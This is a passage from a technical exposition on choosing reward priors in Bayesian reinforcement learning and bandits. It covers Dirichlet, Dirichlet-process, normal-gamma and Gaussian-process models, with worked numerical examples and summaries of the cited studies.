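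Koyluoglu addresses this by sorting the prompts into nine bins, according to how many of eight answers the untrained model gets right, and keeping one Gaussian belief per bin about the standard deviation of the rewards. With binary rewards, a belief about the mean μ would work as well, because the variance is μ(1 − μ). From a starting point of 37.5 per cent, the best test accuracy reached 42.9 per cent with the bins and 41.6 per cent with random prompts. Koyluoglu did not compare the bins with a per-prompt Beta method, so the advantage of pooling over separate beliefs is only inferred from how rarely each prompt comes up.

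## Rewards from a finite list of values: the Dirichlet prior

The Bernoulli model extends to rewards with more than two possible values. In the categorical model, the agent knows the possible values r₁, …, r_k in advance, and each state-action pair gives r_i with an unknown probability θ_i, independently each time. Examples include a slot machine that pays 0, 1 or 10 and a customer's rating on a seven-point scale. The conjugate prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which is also the usual choice for transitions between finitely many states.

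### Counting each value

The Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter α_i for each value on the list. If A is the sum of these parameters, the density for probabilities θ₁, …, θ_k that add up to one is

f(θ₁, …, θ_k) = [Γ(A) / (Γ(α₁) … Γ(α_k))] × θ₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × θ_k^(α_k − 1)

As with the Beta prior, the parameters work as counts: a reward of r_i adds one to α_i and leaves the others alone. ϑ therefore consists of k counts for each state-action pair. Let m_i = α_i/A, which is the agent's probability that the next reward will be r_i. Then

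expected reward = Σ r_i m_i

variance of the unknown mean reward = [Σ r_i² m_i − (Σ r_i m_i)²] / (A + 1)

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the agent's forecast for a single reward. A fraction 1/(A + 1) of this variance comes from uncertainty about the mean, and the rest is randomness that the agent expects to remain however much it learns. The probabilities again determine σ, so σ needs no separate prior. Planning is harder than with two values because each reward splits the tree k ways, but the order of rewards still doesn't affect the agent's beliefs. With three values, five tries of an action can produce 243 sequences of rewards but only 21 different beliefs.

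An agent could shorten the list to two values, good and bad, and use a Beta prior, but it would lose information. *Multinomial Thompson sampling for rating scales and prior considerations for calibrating uncertainty* (Deliu, 2023) simulated a choice between two messages about mood. The simulation was based on an experiment in which 110 people rated one message or the other from 1 to 7, with average ratings of 5.81 and 5.08. Over 1,000 steps, Thompson sampling with a Dirichlet belief had lower regret than versions with a Gaussian or a binary model. The binary version did especially badly when only a rating of 7 counted as a success, because the simulated messages received a 7 with similar probabilities, 0.24 and 0.19.

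### Five zeros in a row

Suppose an action can give a reward of 0, 1 or 10, and the agent starts with a count of 1 for each. It expects an average reward of 11/3, or 3.67. If the first five rewards are all 0, the counts become (6, 1, 1) and the expected reward falls to 11/8, or 1.375. An agent that starts with counts of 1/3 also expects 3.67 at first, but after the same five zeros it expects only 0.61.

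| Starting count for each value | Standard deviation of the mean reward, before any data | Expected reward after five zeros | Standard deviation of the mean reward, after five zeros | Zeros in a row until the expected reward is 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.18 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 7 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.375 | 1.09 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 3.14 | 0.73 | 190 |

The prior thus determines how long the agent keeps trying an action that has never given a 10. If the agent has a safe action that always gives 0.5, it might abandon the unknown action once that action's expected reward falls to 0.5 or below. When the unknown action always gives 0, an agent that starts from counts of 1/3 gives up after 7 tries and loses 3.5, while one that starts from counts of 1 gives up after 19 tries and loses 9.5. But if the unknown action gives 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, its mean is 1 and the agent should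 keep taking it. The chance of giving up before seeing a single 10 is then 48 per cent with starting counts of 1/3 and 14 per cent with starting counts of 1. A Bayes-optimal agent with many choices left would keep trying for longer in both cases, because it also values the information, but how long would still depend on the starting counts.

After the five zeros, the agent's predicted variance for a single reward is still 9.5 with starting counts of 1, and 4.5 with starting counts of 1/3. This variance comes entirely from values that the agent has listed but never observed, so the protection against false certainty depends on how well the list and the counts are chosen. As the starting counts approach zero, the protection disappears, and one reward makes the agent almost certain that the action always gives the same amount.

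### The choice of list

A value missing from the list has probability zero under every distribution the agent considers. Data cannot add it, and if the agent receives such a reward, the posterior is undefined under Bayes' rule. An agent that lists only 0, 1 and 10 also has no reason to look for a reward of 50.

*Bandit Algorithms Based on Thompson Sampling for Bounded Reward Distributions* (Riou and Honda, 2020) uses an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1 for bounded rewards and randomly rounds any reward that falls between grid points. With a spacing of 0.1, for example, a reward of 0.237 becomes 0.3 with probability 0.37 and 0.2 otherwise, which leaves the mean unchanged. The coin toss described earlier is the coarsest version, with only 0 and 1 on the grid. Rounding to tenths adds a variance of at most 0.0025, compared with up to 0.25 for the coin toss.

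A finer grid reduces the rounding noise, but it can strengthen the prior by accident. With 101 grid points and a starting count of 1 for each, the prior has as much weight as 101 observed rewards. Dividing a fixed total count among the grid points avoids this.

The model also doesn't use the order of the values. Suppose the list runs from 0 to 10 in whole numbers, each with a starting count of 1, and the first five rewards are all 9. The probability of another 9 rises to 6/16, while 8, 10 and 0 each have a probability of 1/16. Most people would think an 8 more likely than a 0 after those data, but the Dirichlet update only adds to the count of each value observed. The sizes of the values matter only when the agent computes an average.

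Equal prior counts make the agent optimistic or pessimistic about untried actions, depending on which values are in the list. Adding 100 to the list of 0, 1 and 10 raises the expected reward of an untried action from 3.67 to 27.75, even if no action ever gives 100.

Deliu uses this effect deliberately, to stop Thompson sampling from settling on one of two equally good actions by chance. In simulations with identical actions and mostly high ratings, one action received fewer than a tenth of the choices in about 31 per cent of runs. This no longer happened in any run after Deliu added twenty impossible ratings, from 8 to 27, to the prior's list of values. With a count of 1 for each of the 27 ratings, the initial estimate is 14, while the true average is 5. Real ratings pull the estimate down, so the action with fewer tries tends to have the higher estimate. After 500 tries of an action, its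 estimate is still about 0.46 too high.

Balanced groups help an experimenter compare two treatments, but they require an agent to try inferior actions more often, which reduces its reward. In a simulated rerun of the message experiment, adding three impossible ratings lowered the share of people who received the better message from 86 to 83 per cent.

### Dearden, Friedman and Andre's reward model

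Dearden and colleagues assume that the possible rewards are a finite set of real numbers, fixed in advance along with the states and actions. The prior on the reward probabilities is either a Dirichlet distribution or a sparse variant of it. The agent keeps a count for each reward as well as for each next state. They note in a footnote that the method extends easily to continuous reward distributions such as Gaussians, but they use finite lists for clarity. They therefore do not address how to choose a prior on σ.

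To choose an action, their agent samples several MDPs, including the reward probabilities, from its posterior and solves each one. This gives a range of possible values for each action. The agent adds the expected gain from learning an action's true value to that action's average value, then takes the action with the highest total.

Dearden and colleagues tested the method on two mazes, with 18 and 56 states, in which the agent earns 1 for each flag it delivers and loses 10 if it enters a trap. On the smaller maze, nearly all versions earned more than prioritized sweeping, a standard method that keeps a single estimate of the MDP. The exceptions used very few sampled MDPs. They attribute the advantage to caution, since their agents stopped exploring the trap after a few visits. They ran each method only ten times, and the experiments don't isolate the effect of the reward prior.

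The mazes also show that equal starting counts can make an agent pessimistic, depending on the list of values. If the agent gave −10, 0 and 1 a starting count of 1 each, it would expect a reward of −3 from every untried action. After an action had returned ten rewards of 0, the agent would expect −0.69 from it. Without some added incentive to explore, the agent would therefore prefer actions that had returned only 0 to untried ones.

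### Long lists with few real values

An action may have a long list of possible rewards but only ever give one or two of them. A Dirichlet prior with a count of 1 for every value is slow to learn this. Friedman and Singer (1999), in *Efficient Bayesian Parameter Estimation in Large Discrete Domains*, add a second layer of uncertainty, about which values are possible at all. Their prior first draws the number of possible values, then picks a set of that size at random, and finally puts a Dirichlet distribution with equal counts c on that set. Although the number of sets grows exponentially with the length of the list, the forecast has a simple form. If the agent has seen n rewards with k₀ distinct values, and r_i has appeared n_i times, then

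P(next reward is r_i) = C × (c + n_i) / (c k₀ + n) for a value already seen

P(next reward is r_i) = (1 − C) / (k − k₀) for a value not yet seen

C is the probability that the next reward will be one of the values already seen. It depends on the posterior over the number of possible values, and it rises when the agent keeps seeing the same few rewards.

In the example with 0, 1 and 10, let c = 1 and let the number of possible values be one, two or three with equal probability. The expected reward before any data is again 3.67. After five zeros, the probability that 0 is the only possible reward rises to 68 per cent, and C is 0.944. The expected reward is then 0.31, compared with 1.375 under the plain Dirichlet prior with counts of 1.

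Friedman and Singer tested their prior on predicting the next character in computer files. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 28.02, compared with 28.19 for the better of two established methods. The small overall gain came from characters the model had already seen in the same context. On characters new to the context, its perplexity was above 3,800, compared with 142 and 803 for the other methods. This weakness matters little in text, where new characters are rare and no more important than others. For an agent, however, an unseen reward may be large enough to make exploring worthwhile, and a prior that quickly gives unseen values a low probability can discourage the agent from looking for it. Sparsity is easier to justify for transitions, and Dearden and colleagues introduce it mainly for them.

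Friedman and Singer also show that their method can work with an unlimited list. The method estimates how likely a new value is, but for rewards the agent also needs to know how much that value would be worth.

### Weights on the rewards seen so far

The Dirichlet process, an extension of the Dirichlet distribution to arbitrary sets of values, fills that gap with a base distribution, which is the agent's initial guess at how the rewards are distributed. It also has a total starting count A₀, which measures confidence in the guess. However one divides the possible rewards into groups, the probabilities of the groups have an ordinary Dirichlet distribution. After n rewards with average x̄, the next reward is a fresh draw from the base distribution with probability A₀/(A₀ + n), and otherwise repeats an earlier reward chosen at random. If the base distribution has mean μ₀, the expected reward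 is

(A₀ μ₀ + n x̄) / (A₀ + n)

With A₀ = 3 and a base distribution that gives 0, 1 and 10 equal probability, this is the earlier example again.

Vashishtha and Maillard (2025), in *Leveraging priors on distribution functions for multi-arm bandits*, use this belief for Thompson sampling. On binary rewards, their method did as well as Thompson sampling with a Beta prior. It had much lower regret than Thompson sampling with coin tosses on a crop simulator, where the agent chooses among seven planting dates for maize and the distribution of yields has several peaks, including one at zero for failed harvests. Their method was slower, taking about 18 seconds to run 10,000 steps on the binary problem, compared with two or three seconds for the Beta version.

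As A₀ approaches zero, the posterior depends only on the observed rewards and not on the base distribution. Statisticians call this limit the Bayesian bootstrap. The agent samples a possible mean reward by drawing n random weights from a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1 and taking the weighted average of its n observed rewards. It doesn't need a list of possible reward values, but if it has received five rewards and all were 0, every weighted average is 0 and the agent is certain that the mean is 0.

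Riou and Honda's second algorithm, Non-parametric TS, prevents this by starting each action's history with one imaginary reward equal to the maximum. If the maximum is 10, the sampled mean after n zeros is 10 times the weight on that imaginary reward. It exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 77 per cent after five zeros and 8 per cent after fifty. An agent with a safe action worth 0.5 therefore keeps returning to the unknown action, but less and less often. Riou and Honda proved that the algorithm's regret reaches the asymptotic lower bound for bounded rewards. They do not regard it as strictly posterior sampling. The imaginary reward is hard to interpret as a belief, because a base distribution concentrated on the maximum would rule out every other reward.

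The method requires a known maximum reward. *From Optimality to Robustness* (2021) extends it to some unbounded rewards by computing a bonus from the data, but only for distributions with light tails, in which extreme rewards are very rare.

### Reweighting in MDPs

In an MDP, an action's value also depends on the next state. *From Dirichlet to Rubin* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2022) therefore puts the random weights on targets, each a reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Its algorithm adds imaginary transitions to a state with a reward above the real maximum, and chooses actions using a high quantile of the weighted average instead of a single draw. For S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, its regret bound grows as √(H³SAT), which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors when T is large.

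Tiapkin and colleagues assume known, deterministic rewards in their main analysis, but state that it extends to random ones. If the rewards are unknown, they use observed rewards in the targets and set the imaginary rewards to the maximum of 1. Unlike separate beliefs about rewards and transitions, weighting whole targets keeps each reward together with the state that followed it. In the Chain problem, for example, separate beliefs would leave out the link between the size of the reward and the next state, and so understate the uncertainty about the action's total value.

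In a grid of five rooms, a version of the algorithm had regret similar to posterior sampling's. A neural-network version performed about as well on 57 Atari games as an existing method based on the ordinary bootstrap, so the theoretical advantage did not produce a clear practical benefit. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) also uses the Dirichlet process in deep reinforcement learning, as a prior for randomized value functions.

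## Real-valued rewards: Gaussian models with known and unknown variance

In a Gaussian model, the rewards from each state-action pair are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model doesn't require a list of possible rewards or a known maximum. The agent always has to learn μ. If it also has to learn σ, this changes both how it updates its beliefs and how it explores.

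### Known σ

Suppose the agent knows σ, and its prior on μ is a normal distribution with mean μ0 and variance v0. Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, derives the posterior after n rewards with average x̄. It is again normal, with a variance v and a mean m that satisfy

1/v = 1/v0 + n/σ²

m = v × (μ0/v0 + n x̄/σ²)

Each reward adds 1/σ² to the precision of the belief, and m is an average of μ0 and x̄ weighted by their precisions. Writing κ0 for σ²/v0 gives a simpler form:

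m = (κ0 μ0 + n x̄) / (κ0 + n)  and  v = σ² / (κ0 + n)

The prior is therefore equivalent to κ0 imaginary rewards with average μ0. Setting κ0 to zero gives the flat prior and the posterior variance σ²/n used earlier. The predictive distribution for the next reward is also normal, with mean m and variance v + σ².

For example, let σ = 1, μ0 = 0 and v0 = 1, so that κ0 = 1. After rewards of 2, 4 and 3, the agent's estimate of μ is 9/4 = 2.25, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

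The formula for v contains the number of rewards but not their values. This makes planning easier, because the agent can calculate in advance how certain it will be after trying an action ten times. It also means the agent cannot notice a wrong σ. Rewards of −20, 9 and 20 have the same average as 2, 4 and 3, so they lead to the same belief about μ, even though the first three would be almost impossible if σ were 1.

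### When the assumed σ is wrong

Suppose an action's rewards have a true mean of 1 and a true σ of 2, and the alternative always gives 0. The agent's prior on the action's mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The table shows the agent's probability that the action's mean is above 0, after a bad first reward and after ten typical ones.

| Assumed σ | Estimate after one reward of −1 | Probability that the mean is above 0 | Estimate after ten rewards averaging 1 | Probability that the mean is above 0 |
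|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.80 | 4% | 0.98 | over 99% |
| 2 (correct) | −0.20 | 41% | 0.71 | 91% |
| 8 | −0.02 | 49% | 0.14 | 56% |

The first reward is −1 or lower 16 per cent of the time. After such a reward, the agent that assumes σ = 0.5 almost stops choosing the better action. The agent that assumes σ = 8 avoids this error but is still nearly indifferent between the actions after ten good rewards.

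Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, analyzed how the first kind of mistake affects long-run regret. They studied two actions with Gaussian rewards and an algorithm designed for the wrong variance. Let ρ be the assumed variance divided by the true one. The probability that the agent takes the worse action more than x times falls roughly as x^(−ρ). If ρ is below 1, expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^(1 − ρ), where T is the number of steps, whereas with the right variance it grows only as ln T. An agent that assumes half the true σ has ρ = 1/4, so its regret grows at least about as fast as T^(3/4). The result applies to Thompson sampling with a normal prior and to KL-UCB, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest plausible mean. A large loss is most likely to come from a run of poor early rewards from the best action, as in the table.

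In theory, any underestimate of σ rules out logarithmic regret, but a small one may hardly matter in practice. If the assumed σ is 5 per cent too low, the exponent 1 − ρ is about 0.1. Ignoring constants, T^0.1 stays below ln T until T is around 10^15. *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime* (2021) also found that when the actions' means are close together relative to the horizon, regret changes smoothly with the true variances.

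Overestimating σ does less harm than underestimating it. *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms* (2022) shows that long-run regret increases with the variance the algorithm assumes, whatever the true reward distributions. An inferior action whose mean is lower by Δ contributes about (2σ²/Δ) ln T to the regret, where σ is the assumed value, so doubling σ quadruples the regret. But a larger σ also increases ρ, which makes very large losses rarer.

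Saha and Kveton (2023), in *Only Pay for What Is Uncertain*, call overestimating the variance "typically safe", but it can be harmful when actions share parameters. *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020) constructs problems in which each action's mean reward is linear in its features and the set of available actions changes over time. In these problems, a mismatch between the assumed and true noise can make regret grow linearly for an exponentially large number of steps, even if the true noise is smaller than the agent assumes. The construction needs carefully chosen action sets, so this failure is a risk when beliefs are correlated, not a typical outcome.

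### Unknown σ: the normal-gamma prior

If σ is unknown, the agent needs a joint belief about μ and σ. The conjugate choice is the normal-gamma prior, which describes the spread through the precision τ = 1/σ². It has four parameters and two layers:

- τ has a gamma distribution, with density proportional to τ^(a0 − 1) exp(−b0 τ);
- given τ, the mean μ has a normal distribution with mean μ0 and variance 1/(κ0 τ).

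As before, μ0 is the initial guess at the mean and κ0 is the number of imaginary rewards it is based on. The other two parameters, a0 and b0, describe the noise. The prior mean of τ is a0/b0, and if a0 is above 1, the prior mean of σ² is b0/(a0 − 1). Larger values of a0 make the agent more certain of σ. If a0 and b0 grow without limit while their ratio stays fixed, the model approaches the one with known σ.

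Let S be the sum of the squared deviations of the n rewards from their average x̄. Murphy gives the four updates:

κ = κ0 + n

μ̂ = (κ0 μ0 + n x̄) / (κ0 + n)

a = a0 + n/2

b = b0 + S/2 + κ0 n (x̄ − μ0)² / [2(κ0 + n)]

Here μ̂ is the new centre of the belief about μ. The belief part of the hyperstate, ϑ, consists of these four numbers for each state-action pair. Two of them, κ and a, depend only on how often the agent has taken the action. A planner that adds rewards one at a time can use a shorter rule for b. Each reward r adds κ(r − μ̂)²/[2(κ + 1)] to b, using the values of κ and μ̂ from before the update, so the agent infers more noise when r is further from its estimate.

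The agent samples a possible mean by drawing τ from its gamma distribution and then μ from the normal distribution for that τ. Zhou and colleagues call this two-stage sampling "a big challenge in the computation". That seems too strong for the normal-gamma model, which needs only two standard random draws per state-action pair, far less work than solving the sampled MDP.

The prior also links μ and σ in a way that a designer might not want. Given σ, the variance of μ is σ²/κ0, so the larger σ is, the more uncertain the agent must be about μ. Murphy defends this link on the ground that σ sets the scale on which the agent measures rewards, but it rules out some reasonable beliefs. For example, no normal-gamma prior can represent the beliefs of an agent that is confident an action's mean is between 0 and 1 but has no idea whether σ is 0.1 or 10.

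### Why the belief about the mean has heavy tails

For any fixed σ, the belief about μ is normal. Averaging over the unknown σ turns it into a Student-t distribution with

centre μ̂, 2a degrees of freedom, and scale √(b / (a κ))

A t distribution is bell-shaped, like a normal one, but extreme values are more probable because it mixes normal distributions of different widths. Small values of σ give narrow curves, which add to the peak but contribute almost nothing far from the centre. The tails therefore come mostly from the wide curves that large values of σ give, even if those values are improbable. The forecast for the next reward is a t distribution for the same reason, with the same centre and degrees of freedom but a larger scale, √(b(κ + 1)/(a κ)).

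Each reward adds one degree of freedom to the t distribution, which is close to normal with thirty or more. With very few, its tails can be too heavy for planning, because the mean exists only with more than one degree of freedom. If a0 is 1/2 or less, an untried action therefore has no expected reward, and the Bellman equation is undefined until the agent has tried it.

### Three rewards, step by step

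Let μ0 = 0, κ0 = 1, a0 = 1 and b0 = 1/2, and let the rewards again be 2, 4 and 3. Then n = 3, x̄ = 3 and S = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, which gives

κ = 1 + 3 = 4

μ̂ = (0 + 9)/4 = 2.25

a = 1 + 3/2 = 2.5

b = 0.5 + 1 + (1 × 3 × 9)/(2 × 4) = 0.5 + 1 + 3.375 = 4.875

The belief about the mean is a t distribution centred on 2.25, with 5 degrees of freedom and a scale of √(4.875/10) = 0.70. With σ known to be 1, the centre was the same and the standard deviation was 0.5. The next table shows both agents' beliefs after each reward.

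| Rewards so far | Centre | b | Degrees of freedom | Scale, σ unknown | Standard deviation, σ known to be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2, 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2, 4, 3 | 2.25 | 4.875 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

When σ is known, every reward increases the precision of the belief by the same amount. When σ is unknown, the second reward, 4, increases the scale because it is far from the 1 the agent expected.

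The difference matters most for unlikely outcomes. If a rival action always gives 1, the probability that the uncertain action has a lower mean is 6.7 per cent with σ unknown and 0.6 per cent with σ known to be 1. The probability that its mean is below 0 is 1.2 per cent with σ unknown and about three in a million with σ known. A normal distribution with the same scale as the t distribution, 0.70, would give 0.06 per cent, so most of the 1.2 per cent comes from the t distribution's heavier tails.

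### How a badly placed μ0 inflates the noise

In this example, the final b of 4.875 is the sum of 0.5 from the prior, 1 from the spread of the rewards, and 3.375 from the gap between μ0 = 0 and the average reward of 3. The agent expects σ² to be 4.875/1.5 = 3.25, although the sample variance of the three rewards is only 1.

This follows from the link between μ and σ. With κ0 = 1, the prior puts μ within about one σ of μ0. An average reward far from μ0 is then evidence either that μ is unusual for its σ or that σ is large, and the update divides the blame between the two. The same three rewards give very different beliefs under other choices of μ0 and κ0, with a0 and b0 unchanged:

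| μ0 | κ0 | Centre | b | Expected σ² | Scale of the belief about the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.25 | 4.875 | 3.25 | 0.70 |
| −10 | 1 | −0.25 | 64.875 | 43.25 | 2.55 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 2.99 | 1.545 | 1.03 | 0.45 |

This effect also occurs when a designer sets μ0 high to make untried actions attractive. Once ordinary rewards arrive, the agent overestimates the noise, so it explores for longer than the high initial estimate alone would imply. The overestimate shrinks with more data, because the gap's contribution to b never exceeds κ0(x̄ − μ0)²/2 while a keeps growing. A small κ0 nearly removes the overestimate, as the last row shows, but also makes the agent much less certain about the mean of an untried action.

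The Gaussian model does not require a gamma prior on τ. Other priors on the spread, such as a uniform prior on σ, are possible and can give very different results when the agent has seen only a few rewards.

### What a Gaussian model gets wrong

Rewards in practice are rarely Gaussian. If they are bounded between 0 and 1, a Gaussian model still gives some probability to a mean of 1.2, so the agent may keep exploring an action for a payoff that cannot occur. The bounds also limit the standard deviation for a given mean. With a mean of 0.95, for example, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.22, but the normal-gamma update does not use this constraint.

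Discrete and skewed rewards cause a more serious problem. In Gaussian data, the sample average and the sample spread are independent, so a misleading average does not usually come with a misleadingly small spread. If large rewards are rare, a sample that misses them makes both the average and the spread too small. The earlier action that gives 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise has a mean of 1 and a σ of 3, and its first five rewards are all 0 with probability 59 per cent. An agent that started from the worked example's prior then has a belief centred on 0 with a scale of 0.15, and gives a probability of only 0.7 per cent to a mean above 0.5. If it uses Thompson sampling and a rival action always gives 0.5, it will return to the better action about once in 140 steps.

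If the sixth reward is 10, the centre rises to 1.43 and the scale increases eightfold, to 1.24. A single large reward is enough to undo the false certainty, but the agent has to take the action to receive it. A Dirichlet prior that includes 10 as a possible value gives the agent a reason to keep trying the action during the run of zeros. The Gaussian model cannot similarly represent a payoff that the agent knows is possible but has not yet seen.

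In many problems, a Gaussian model does little harm even when the rewards aren't Gaussian. The sample average estimates the mean correctly whatever the distribution, and with enough data its error is close to normal. *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime* shows that when the actions' means are close, only the means and variances of the rewards affect Gaussian Thompson sampling in the limit. Saha and Kveton got good results from a normal-gamma belief on binary rewards and on other rewards between 0 and 1. The main exception is an action that gives rare large rewards, because the agent may abandon it before it has enough data for the normal approximation to hold.

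The assumption that rewards are independent over time can matter as much as the assumed shape of their distribution. Fan and Glynn considered KL-UCB with Gaussian rewards and the correct variance, but with each reward having a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one from the same action. Regret then grows at least about as fast as T^(2/3), because correlated rewards contain less information than the same number of independent ones. An agent in an MDP could face this problem if its state description omits a slowly changing variable that affects the reward.

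### Gaussian processes: learning from similar actions

The models so far treat each state-action pair separately. This does not work if states or actions are continuous, because the agent may never visit the same pair twice. A Gaussian process is a prior on a whole function, under which the function's values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. Its mean function gives the expected value at each point, and its kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two points. A typical kernel makes the correlation high for nearby points and close to zero for distant ones.

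Dallaire, Besse and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian reinforcement learning in continuous POMDPs with gaussian processes*, applied this idea to control problems in which the agent cannot observe the state directly. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues summarise it, the reward is

r = g(s, a) + noise

where g has a Gaussian process prior and the noise is normal with mean zero. A separate, independent Gaussian process describes the transitions, and a third describes the observations. The agent plans by searching forward through a tree of possible futures.

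Two state-action pairs are enough to show how information spreads. Suppose the agent's prior on each pair's mean reward has mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation between them is c, and the noise variance is 0.25. The agent tries the first pair and receives a reward of 2. Its belief about the second pair, which it has never tried, becomes normal with

mean = 2c / 1.25  and  variance = 1 − c² / 1.25

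If c is 0.9, the estimate for the untried pair rises to 1.44 and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.59. If c is 0, neither changes, as in the independent models. With a suitable kernel, an agent that has found that forty squares of a floor are worthless can conclude that the forty-first is probably worthless too.

The kernel is a strong assumption about the rewards and can be wrong. If one square contains a trap that gives −10 without noise, and the kernel gives a neighbouring square a correlation of 0.6 with it, the agent expects −6 from the neighbour and may avoid a safe path. As with a known σ, when the kernel and noise variance are fixed, the posterior variance depends on which pairs the agent has tried and not on the rewards it received, so surprising rewards do not make the agent less certain. The exact update also uses every past observation instead of a few running totals, so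 the stored belief grows with experience.

Dallaire and colleagues tested their method on a simulated blimp problem and reported that it learned good models of the sensors and actuators. This result supports the approach as a whole but provides little evidence about the reward model in particular. Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, that regret averaged over the prior is at most of order H√(γ_T T) over T steps with horizon H, where γ_T is the information the agent expects to gain about the unknown function. Some earlier bounds did not properly allow for an unbounded set of states. Flynn and colleagues dealt with this by showing that, with high probability, the states the agent visits stay within a ball of nearly constant radius.

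### Beliefs about rewards and beliefs about returns

*Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) also uses the normal-gamma distribution, but for the return of each state-action pair rather than its immediate reward. The return is the total discounted reward from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. Its mean is the action's Q-value, so the agent can compare actions without a model of the transitions.

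The same four parameters then describe the return instead of a single reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, returns can be as high as 100, so μ0 and b0 need a different scale than they would for rewards. The spread of the return also includes the randomness of every later transition, so in most random environments it is positive even if each reward is deterministic.

A normal distribution is easier to justify for returns than for single rewards. Dearden, Friedman and Russell point out that a return is a sum of many random rewards, so by the central limit theorem it should be roughly normal if γ is close to 1 and the optimal policy keeps the agent moving through the whole environment.

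The update is harder to justify. The normal-gamma formulas require independent samples of the quantity in question. An agent with a belief about immediate rewards observes such a sample at every step. An agent with a belief about returns observes only one reward and the next state, and has to fill in the rest of the return from its own beliefs. Dearden, Friedman and Russell tried two ways of doing this:

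- Moment updating treats the reward plus the discounted return from the next state as one observation, using the mean and variance that the agent currently expects. It needs only simple formulas, but κ rises by one as if the agent had seen a complete return. Doubt about the next state's value ends up in the estimate of the noise instead of the uncertainty about the mean, so the agent becomes overconfident and may stop exploring too early.
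- Mixture updating averages the posteriors that would follow from each possible return, then replaces the result with the closest normal-gamma distribution. It is more cautious but requires numerical integration.

Both methods keep the beliefs about different state-action pairs independent, even though the Bellman equation links their values. Learning that one state is valuable should immediately raise the value of every action that leads there. In Bayesian Q-learning, the agent has to take those actions again before their values change. Dearden, Friedman and Andre give this as a reason for later switching to the model-based method described above.

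Some later methods still place the belief on values but keep the links between them. Gaussian process temporal-difference learning, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues also describe, puts a Gaussian process on the Q-values of a fixed policy and treats each reward as a noisy observation of the difference between one Q-value and the discounted next one. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) starts with a prior on the optimal Q-values and uses the data to narrow it towards functions that satisfy the Bellman equation. When rewards are deterministic, the method must allow a small error in the fit. Reducing that tolerance makes the posterior more accurate but the sampling less efficient.

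## When a uniform prior on the standard deviation sends the posterior to zero

Strens and Ghavamzadeh et al. both advise against a uniform prior on σ, the standard deviation of an action's rewards. A designer who knows nothing about σ might choose this prior because it gives every positive value the same density. Strens writes that it would lead to "asymptotic behavior of likelihood" at σ = 0, whereas Ghavamzadeh et al., who take their Gaussian reward model from Strens, write that it could make the posterior converge to σ = 0.

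A density can be infinitely high at one point and still leave almost no probability near it, so Strens and the survey are making different claims. If Strens is right, a program that searches for the peak of the density will go wrong. If the survey is right, the agent becomes certain of the mean reward and has no further reason to explore. The survey's claim is true only if an action has been tried at least three times and has given exactly the same reward each time, which is common in reinforcement learning.

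### The posterior for σ

Give μ a flat prior over the whole real line and σ a prior density proportional to σ^(−k), where k can be any real number. Lee, Chiang and Sugiyama (2023), in *The Choice of Noninformative Priors for Thompson Sampling in Multiparameter Bandit Models*, use this family because it includes several standard priors for an agent with no prior knowledge. After n rewards with average x̄ and sum of squared deviations S, the prior times the Gaussian likelihood is

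p(μ, σ | rewards) ∝ σ^(−(n + k)) exp(−[S + n(μ − x̄)²] / (2σ²))

To get the belief about σ alone, integrate over μ. For a fixed σ, the factor that contains μ is a bell curve whose area is proportional to σ, so one power of σ cancels:

p(σ | rewards) ∝ σ^(−(n − 1 + k)) exp(−S / (2σ²))

The power of σ favours small values, while the exponential rules out values too small to explain the differences between the rewards. If there are no differences, S is zero and the exponential equals 1 for every σ, so it no longer offsets the growth of the power as σ approaches zero.

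One more reward exactly equal to x̄ would raise n by one and leave S unchanged, so a prior with k = 2 has the same effect on the posterior for σ as two imaginary rewards equal to x̄. A negative k reduces the effective number of rewards.

### Uniform on which scale

A prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another. A uniform prior on σ² makes larger values of σ more probable, because the interval from σ = 1 to σ = 2 covers three units of σ² and the interval from 2 to 3 covers five. In general, a flat density on some function of σ gives σ a density proportional to the absolute slope of that function. If we write this density as proportional to σ^(−k), a uniform prior on σ² has k = −1, since the slope of σ² is 2σ. A uniform prior on σ has k = 0, on log σ k = 1, on the inverse standard deviation ψ = 1/σ k = 2, and on the precision τ = 1/σ² k = 3.

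Lee and colleagues give a more extreme case. Statisticians often describe a Gaussian by its natural parameters, μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). A prior that is uniform in these parameters has k = 5, equivalent to five imaginary rewards with no spread. A warning about "a uniform prior" is therefore ambiguous unless its author says which parameters the prior is uniform in. Strens and the survey both specify the standard deviation, so their warnings concern k = 0.

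### When the rewards differ

If at least two rewards differ, S is positive, and for every k the density of σ falls to zero as σ does, because the exponential shrinks faster than any power can grow. The rewards 2, 4 and 3 from the earlier example have S = 2. With a uniform prior on σ, the probability that σ is below 0.1 is less than one in 10^44, and the density peaks at √(S/(n − 1)) = 1, the ordinary sample standard deviation.

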